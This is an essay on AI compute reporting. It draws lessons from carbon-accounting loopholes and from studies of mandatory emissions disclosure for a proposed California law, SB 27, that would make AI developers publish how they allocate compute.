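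In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on more than one approach. A large majority of members favoured developing two market-based measures that would support different claims, according to the board's minutes (*Independent Standard Board*, 2026). One would require clean power to be new, local and matched in time. The other would keep annual matching and wide geographic limits so that more buyers take part. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. The next draft is due in the second quarter of 2027, according to the news site Trellis.

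In November 2026 Amazon promised to cut its emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity by 65 percent from 2019 to 2030 (Clancy 2026, *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge*). If its electricity use tripled over that period, it could meet the target and still emit 5 percent more from electricity than in 2019. Amazon says that emissions per megawatt-hour show whether its power is getting cleaner, and that it will keep publishing total emissions. It has not disclosed the 2019 figure it will measure the cut against.

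Certificates lower reported emissions because the rules let a company buy the label "renewable" separately from the electricity. No AI law lets a developer buy the label "safety research", although California could create such a market by accident if it let developers meet a minimum for risk mitigation by paying for safety computing elsewhere. But a developer can also relabel its own jobs without changing the work its chips do. The GHG Protocol's requirement for two figures would help here. A developer could publish its GPU-hours by team or type of job next to the shares it calculates from them, so that readers could see how much the sorting had changed the result.

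### Forest credits and inflated baselines

Companies buy carbon offsets as credits of one tonne each. *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* reports that half of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies, have net-zero targets, and that many companies use or plan to use credits. Under the GHG Protocol, companies report scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions without subtracting credits, but a company may advertise a net figure alongside them that does subtract credits.

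For a project that protects a forest, the number of credits depends on a baseline, which is a forecast of the deforestation that would have happened without it:

Credits = (baseline loss − actual loss) × carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares without its project, the forest loses 400, and each hectare lost would release 500 tonnes. The project earns 300,000 credits, one for each tonne. If similar forests without a project lost only 450 hectares, the project saved 50 hectares, or 25,000 tonnes, and eleven of every twelve credits represent no reduction in emissions. Nobody can observe how much forest would have been lost without the project, and under the older rules the developer prepared the forecast.

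West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, tested 26 forest conservation projects in six countries. For each project, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas where past deforestation had followed a similar path, and compared deforestation in the two after the project began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation.

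Eighteen of the projects had published enough data to compare credits with results. They expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.4 million, about 6 percent, matched emissions they had prevented. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions.

Verra, which registered the projects, objected that synthetic controls miss local causes of deforestation. Mitchard and colleagues (2023) replied in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, arguing that the global tree-cover maps behind the study were unsuitable, the comparison areas were poorly matched, and calculation errors biased the results against the projects. Mitchard co-founded a company that sells forest maps to the carbon market, though that does not make the criticism wrong. A road or a new mine can make one forest far more vulnerable than another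 with the same history, so the estimate for any single project is doubtful.

The overall conclusion has more support. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimated that less than 16 percent of those credits represented real reductions.

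| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Supplying cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China; forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

The estimate for forests is about four times West and colleagues' 6 percent, but it still means that three in four credits represented no emissions reduction. West contributed to both papers, so they are not fully independent. Developers can also argue that many of the credits were issued under rules that registries have since tightened. In 2023 Verra introduced a method for forest projects that uses deforestation data supplied by the registry for a whole region instead of the developer's own forecast.

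Baselines can be inflated only when they depend on a figure that nobody can observe and someone gains from exaggerating it. SB 27's monthly shares should largely avoid this problem because they report how a developer used its chips last month, which can be observed. A rule that gave credit for restraint would reintroduce the problem. If developers agreed to slow down and measured their cuts against the computing they had planned, each would gain by announcing a larger plan first. A cap on actual use avoids this. Tests of whether AI research has sped up also need a baseline, but they use a past period that others can examine.

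### Credits for destroying waste gases

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned credits for preventing 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning the gas cost far less than the credits were worth.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and produces HFC-23 as waste equal to 2 percent of that. Destroying those 200 tonnes earns 2.34 million credits. If the factory lets the waste rise to 3 percent and destroys all of it, it earns 3.51 million credits and releases no more HFC-23 than before. But the buyers of the extra credits may emit another 1.17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, without any reduction to offset it.

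Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, examined every Russian project that destroyed either gas under Joint Implementation, a Kyoto Protocol scheme for trading credits between industrialised countries. They found that every project increased its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for destroying the extra gas.

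The study covers only a handful of projects in one country, but the same factories had produced less waste before the extra gas was worth money, which suggests that they produced more to earn credits. Probst and colleagues found that a high share of HFC-23 reductions were real, which is consistent with this because destroying gas that a factory would have released anyway is a real reduction. The abuse involves only the extra gas, so regulators can keep most of the benefit by limiting credits to a factory's historical rate of waste. The EU went further and barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market in 2013.

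The factories made more waste because they earned more from each unit than they spent producing and destroying it. AI developers would face a weaker version of this incentive under rules that limit how they divide their compute. A minimum share for risk mitigation would reward a developer for using more GPU-hours on safety work, whether or not the work was useful. A cap on the share used for research would reward it for using more chips on anything else.

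Extra computing is expensive, however, while extra waste gas was nearly free. Adding computing only to raise a research allowance would make little financial sense while customers were waiting for chips, but more for a developer with idle equipment. Capping the amount of research compute, rather than its share of the total, would remove the incentive.

### Dirty plants under new owners

Selling a plant takes its emissions out of a company's later reports. Investors, customers and regulators press some owners much harder than others, so a company under pressure has a reason to sell to one under less pressure.

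Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied nearly 900 sales of polluting American plants from 2000 to 2020. Companies were more likely to sell when they came under environmental pressure. The buyers faced less pressure and often already had a supply relationship or a joint venture with the seller. Pollution from the plants did not fall after the sales. The sellers nonetheless talked more about sustainability in calls with investors, received better environmental ratings and had lower compliance costs.

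The study measured toxic chemicals, which companies report to the US EPA site by site, so its results may not carry over exactly to greenhouse gases. The study was possible because these site reports continued under the new owner. With company totals alone, the researchers would have seen only that the sellers had become cleaner.

Companies can lower their reported emissions by selling plants, and the GHG Protocol partly corrects for this by requiring them to recalculate their base-year emissions. Suppose a company emits a million tonnes and sells a plant that emits 400,000. Its total falls by 40 percent, but it must also subtract the plant's emissions from its base year, so it cannot present the sale as progress towards its target. The recalculation does not help a reader who compares this year's total with a competitor's. If the seller still buys the plant's output, the emissions should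 reappear in its scope 3, which it may choose not to report.

Of the four causes, this one is the most clearly present in AI. If a reporting duty depends on who owns the equipment, a company can move work to someone else's equipment and stop reporting it, even though the work continues. Moving a computing job is also much easier than selling a chemical plant. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring the company that directs the work to report it, whoever owns the chips, and by collecting cloud provider records that stay comparable when a customer changes.

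### Counterparts in compute reporting

Dean and Larsen's biggest worries include computing done outside the company and misclassified capabilities research. They note that both can happen without explicit deception, because staff under pressure to meet a number tend to decide doubtful cases in the way that helps them meet it. These are forecasts about a system that no developer has yet had to use.

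| Possible counterpart | Carbon pattern with a similar cause | Evidence from AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling capabilities work as safety work | Renewable energy certificates | Predicted |
| Moving work to outside providers | Plant sales | Outside computing is common; its use to avoid a reporting rule is only predicted |
| Training on another model's outputs | Plant sales | The technique is common; its use to avoid a reporting rule is only predicted |
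| Staying just under a threshold | None of the four | Documented for chips under export controls; only predicted for training compute |
| Measuring restraint against an inflated plan | Forest credits | Predicted |
| Adding computing to a favoured category | Waste-gas credits | Predicted |

The lack of documented cases of developers mislabelling their work in mandatory allocation reports is weak reassurance, because no developer has had to file one. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety tests rose closely with models' general capabilities and training compute, so a company could easily present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The study did not show that any company had misreported its spending.

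Developers rent chips and train on other models' outputs mainly to save time and money, but both practices can leave compute out of a report whatever the motive. A regulator that wants a complete figure therefore has to write the rule to cover both, and cannot rely on penalties for bad intent.

The evidence on training compute thresholds also doesn't show whether companies meant to avoid the law. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but better methods alone could explain that. The chip market offers a clearer case. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high calculating speed with data links of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, a version of its A100 with the same calculating speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. This was legal and public, and the government took a year to replace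 the rule with one that covered the A800.

That case suggests that AI companies will design products around a numerical limit when a large market depends on it. It is weaker evidence about training runs, because Nvidia could slow the links and still sell a useful chip, whereas a developer that shrinks a training run may get a worse model. Developers whose planned runs are only slightly above the threshold should be the most tempted to shrink them.

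Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure state that the company has not moved capabilities work outside the report or misclassified it. An executive who signed this statement could no longer treat either practice as a harmless reading of the rules. The statement would be less useful for borderline research, because the company could sincerely believe its own classification.

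## What mandatory carbon reporting changed in firms' behaviour

Some companies cut their emissions as well as improving their figures. Most studies of mandatory carbon reporting find that emissions fell by about 8 percent after the figures became public. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a law covered some firms but not similar ones.

In a difference-in-differences study, researchers compare the change at firms covered by a rule with the change at similar firms outside it. If covered firms cut their emissions from 100 tonnes to 85 while the others cut theirs from 100 to 95, the estimated effect of the rule is a 10-tonne reduction, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

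### Britain's duty for listed companies

Since October 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU from 2009 to 2018. It used emissions data from site reports under the EU ETS, which accredited verifiers had checked both before and after the UK requirement took effect. Changes in how the UK companies calculated their annual totals therefore could not have affected the comparison.

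Direct emissions at the UK companies fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. Gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, did not change significantly. Companies with many sites, spread over several industries or countries, cut their emissions less than simpler ones.

The reporting duty revealed little new about direct emissions. Anyone could already look up each site's emissions in a public EU register, though finding a company's total meant working out which sites it owned. More than two thirds of the UK companies had also been reporting voluntarily to CDP. Downar and colleagues suggest that the annual report publicly shamed companies by exposing their totals to customers, employees and investors. Their tests do not show which of these groups mattered. The same law also required companies to report on other environmental matters, human rights and staff diversity,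 so the carbon figure may not be the only cause of the change in their behaviour.

The effect also faded. UK companies kept their emissions down for about two years, after which the gap with the other companies closed.

The estimated cut in emissions depends on how researchers treat closures. Downar and colleagues left out sites that shut, even temporarily, because the owners probably had other reasons for closing them. Treating every closure as a response to the reporting requirement would raise the estimate from 8 percent to about 25 percent.

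*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same law and estimated the cut at about 16 percent. It used companies' voluntary reports and estimates from commercial data firms, and these figures are easier to lower without cutting emissions than those in verified site reports. Another version of the paper attributes the cuts to pressure from investors, competitors and other interested groups. It also found that share prices rose for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and fell for those that disclosed high ones.

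### Measuring and publishing in the United States

Under the American Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, sites started measuring their emissions in 2010, but the US EPA did not publish the figures until January 2012. The delay allowed researchers to separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing. The agency's plan to end most of the program was still a proposal in July 2026, according to *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026).

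Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared about 3,300 American industrial sites a year with about 385 Canadian ones from 2010 to 2013, excluding power stations. Large Canadian sites had been publishing their emissions since 2004, so nothing comparable changed for them in 2012, when American sites' emissions were first published. After publication, American emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to Canadian ones, and the result held when Tomar extended the data to 2016.

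Measuring emissions alone had no statistically significant effect on them during the two years when only the regulator saw the reports. To test this, Tomar had to estimate carbon dioxide emissions for 2008 and 2009 from records of carbon monoxide, which comes from the same fires. The result is consistent with anything from a 3 percent cut in emissions to an 11 percent rise.

Tomar attributes the cuts to benchmarking, in which managers compare their site with similar ones and discover that they could do better. The American reports are useful for this because many give details of individual boilers and furnaces. Once the reports were public, emissions from sites in the same industry became more alike, and the sites that cut most tended to be in groups whose members had used very different equipment and fuels.

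One test uses the delay in publishing emissions figures. In 2012, managers could see their competitors' figures for 2010 but not yet those for 2011. Sites that were dirtier than their neighbours in the 2010 figures cut emissions more in 2012, while the unpublished 2011 figures did not predict the cuts. If dirty sites had just been catching up as technology improved, the 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well. The result was borderline in the full sample but clearer among the dirtier half of sites.

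Some of the available emissions cuts were quick to make. Tomar mentions a boiler at an arsenal in New York State, where engineers installed new controls and sensors in three days and cut carbon dioxide emissions by 4 percent. Burning less fuel also saves money, so managers have a reason to copy a cleaner competitor even if nobody outside the industry reads the reports.

Fear of future laws seems to have added to the cuts. Sites cut emissions about 5 percent more in states whose senators had voted for more climate bills. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. When the figures came out, share prices moved in much the same way for owners of dirty and clean sites.

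Investors may have more influence when a company reports its emissions in its own financial filings. Tomar (2023) argues on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that the SEC's proposed climate rule might have cut emissions through investor scrutiny, even if it did little for benchmarking.

### Power stations below the threshold

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the power stations that Tomar left out. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.) They used data on 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018 to compare those covered by the same American program with exempt ones, most of which emitted too little to have to report. As in Britain, the emissions were already public, but in a database that was harder to use.

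Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour fell by 7 percent at covered plants relative to exempt ones, and by 10 percent at covered plants that belonged to listed companies. Yang and colleagues see the larger fall as a sign of shareholder pressure. In contrast, Tomar found larger cuts at industrial sites whose owners were not listed, but puts little weight on that comparison.

Coal and oil plants covered by the program were more likely than exempt ones to switch fuels, but cheap gas could also explain this, since American gas was becoming cheap compared with coal at the time. Yang and colleagues question why cheap gas would make a coal plant just above the reporting threshold switch more readily than one just below it. But their main comparison includes plants of every size, and a large coal plant may have had more to gain from cheap gas than a small oil plant that runs only on days of highest demand.

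Yang, Muller and Liang also found that companies with both reporting and exempt plants let emissions per megawatt-hour rise by 25 to 56 percent at the exempt ones. In a later version of the study, they conclude that the 7 percent cut disappears when they look at whole companies instead of single plants.

That is a serious finding, but the dirtier small plants can hardly explain it alone. Suppose a company has a covered plant that emits a million tonnes and an exempt one that emits 10,000, and both keep generating the same amount of electricity. A 7 percent cut at the first saves 70,000 tonnes, while a 56 percent rise at the second adds only 5,600. To cancel out the saving, the company would also have had to move a lot of generation between plants. The missing effect may also reflect a weak comparison, because 93 percent of the company-level observations in the 2021 version came from owners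 with at least one covered plant, which left few unaffected companies for comparison.

For compute reporting, how the exempt plants responded matters more than the exact size of the cut. Their response suggests that owners cared about the published figure and were less careful with the emissions it left out. A developer could likewise be less careful with small jobs or a subsidiary if its reports omitted them.

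### Total emissions and emissions per unit

The studies agree better on the direction of the change than on what fell.

| Study | Emissions data | Change in total emissions | Change per unit of output, sales or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | Verified site reports | −8% | −10% to −13% |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | Voluntary reports and commercial estimates | −16% | Not given |
| Tomar | Site reports to regulators | −7.9% | About −7% |
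| Yang and colleagues | Government database of power stations | Not given | −7% |

As with Amazon's pledge to cut emissions per megawatt-hour, a fall in emissions per unit does not guarantee a fall in the total. The power-station result, even if correct, is therefore weak evidence of how much carbon dioxide reached the atmosphere. The British and industrial American studies are more informative because they found falls in both measures, which suggests that companies did not simply produce less. Tomar's per-unit figure is the less certain of the two because it relies on other pollutants to estimate how much each site produced, and it loses statistical significance in one version of the analysis.

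A newer study covers far more rules. In *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, Tan, Luo and Su (2026) collected reporting mandates from 45 countries between 2000 and 2023 and found a 7.5 percent fall in emissions per unit. Mandates tended to work better when they came from a government instead of a stock exchange, did not let companies opt out by explaining why, covered only greenhouse gases, clearly defined what to report, and applied to particular industries.

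SB 27 would share most of these features, as a state law that requires a specific report from one industry. Its weak point is defining what to report, because the line between capabilities and safety research is still unsettled. The evidence comparing designs is also weaker than the evidence for the average effect, because countries that write strict rules may differ in other ways. Tan and colleagues found that carbon prices and national climate performance also affected the results.

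They report that scope 3 emissions also fell, and take this as evidence that companies did not just shift emissions to their suppliers. That inference is only as reliable as the scope 3 figures, which companies often estimate from spending.

### Emissions that left California

California began charging large industrial sites for their emissions in January 2013, through a market in allowances. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real effects of climate policy*, found that companies short of finance responded by moving production and emissions to other states, while companies with easy access to finance did not.

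In a 2021 working paper, Bartram and colleagues followed 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Financially constrained companies cut emissions at their California plants by 33 percent relative to their plants elsewhere. The same companies raised emissions at their plants in other states by 29 percent relative to plants whose owners had no site in California. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21 percent.

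These companies mostly moved work to similar plants with spare capacity, often in nearby or less regulated states. One petroleum company, which had campaigned against the market, reduced emissions at a large California refinery by 8 percent over three years. Emissions at some of its large refineries in other states, including Louisiana and Texas, rose by more than 10 percent.

A carbon price, rather than disclosure alone, caused this shift. Plants in every state were already reporting to the US EPA under the same national rules, so reporting cannot explain why California plants behaved differently. But those national reports made the shift visible. With only its own figures, California would have seen its emissions fall but could not have known that they had risen elsewhere.

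Computing workloads are easier to move than refining, since many of them can run on rented chips abroad. A cap on research compute that counted only data centres in California would mainly change where developers did their research. SB 27 applies to developers rather than sites, which is the better design as long as the reports cover their computing everywhere.

### Whether published compute figures would slow developers or spur them

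A cement company that learns it burns more fuel than its competitors can cut its emissions and its fuel bill together, and it wins no customers by emitting more. AI developers, by contrast, want as much compute as they can get, because having more than their competitors lets them run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. The carbon studies are fairly good evidence that companies react to published figures about their competitors, but much weaker evidence that AI developers would react with restraint.

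Political pressure is the first reason to think that reporting would restrain AI developers. In Tomar's study, sites cut emissions more where their senators favoured climate laws, and AI developers also face legislators who are considering stricter rules. A developer that devoted far more of its compute to self-improvement than its competitors would be an obvious target for them. One that reported the smallest share of compute for safety might have trouble with its own staff, some of whom could leave for a competitor.

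Published figures could also reduce developers' fear of falling behind, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed for companies' neglect of safety practices. Accurate figures would help if part of that fear comes from overestimating what competitors are doing. A developer could also slow down with less risk if it could see, from audits it trusted, that its competitors had slowed down too.

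A large compute figure, by contrast, is good advertising. Investors, customers and job applicants see it as a sign that a developer is serious, and they might go elsewhere if the figure is small. The chief executive of a developer in second place could cite the leader's figure to the board as a reason to buy more chips.

Benchmarking could also spread ways of making models more capable. Tomar cites a study by Fetter and colleagues of American fracking companies, which inject fluid underground to release oil and gas. Once the law made them disclose their chemicals, companies moved towards the mixtures of their more productive competitors. This is a closer parallel to AI than the cement works, because the companies were learning how to produce more. If monthly figures showed that a leading developer had moved much of its compute from the main training run to reinforcement learning, its competitors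 would have a strong hint about what was working. SB 27's three broad categories would reveal much less, but they would also give outsiders less to check.

Tomar warns that disclosing proprietary details may also discourage innovation, since a company gains less from a discovery that competitors can quickly copy. In AI, such disclosure could slow the leading developer while helping the others catch up. Whether the field as a whole moved faster or slower would depend on which effect was larger.

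Even publishing the share of resources that developers devote to safety research could raise or lower that share. American sites became more alike after their emissions were published, and dirtier sites made larger cuts, perhaps partly because burning less fuel also saves money. Safety research doesn't automatically save money in this way. If one developer reported 10 percent and its competitors reported 4 percent, the competitors might feel pressure to do more, or the first might conclude that it could do less.

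The effect of disclosure depends largely on what developers believed about each other beforehand. Suppose two developers each use 60 percent of their compute for capabilities research. The published figures would give both some room to slow down if each had assumed the other was using 80 percent, but they would push both to do more if each had assumed 40 percent.

Compute reporting might also change little. Developers follow each other closely and may already have a fair idea of their competitors' computing power. When chips are scarce, a developer that wants more may be unable to get them. However, the British companies and American power stations responded to figures that were already public in a less convenient form, so developers might react even if the reports contained no new information. The British response faded within a few years, and a reaction to compute figures might too.

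The risk of spurring competition seems greatest when developers report total compute, which directly measures a competitive advantage. Reporting only the share used for research is safer, because a developer can have a high research share and few chips. But readers need the totals to tell whether research is growing, so the most useful figure for the public is also the most likely to provoke competitors. A binding cap would limit the damage, because a developer already at its limit could not respond to a competitor's research share by raising its own.

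Keeping the figures confidential would avoid the problem but probably lose the benefit too. The American sites did not significantly cut emissions while only the US EPA could see their reports. The EU's AI Act keeps each model's training compute private, so reporting it is unlikely to change how much compute developers use, although the legal duties triggered by crossing the threshold might. Measuring should have even less effect in AI than in industry, because developers already track their compute closely.

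No comparable study of public compute reports can exist yet, because no law has required a developer to publish them. A future study would also be difficult, because SB 27 would cover about five companies, and the twenty-four in the British research were already a small group. The developers SB 27 did not cover would be smaller or based abroad, and their use of compute might change for different reasons.

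California could make the effect easier to detect by copying the American program's delay. If the state collected several months of audited figures before publishing any, researchers could later see how developers had allocated their compute while competitors and the public could not yet see the figures. Developers that had kept their job logs could supply figures for some of those months retrospectively. But developers would know that publication was coming and might adjust early, so figures from before the law passed would be a better baseline.
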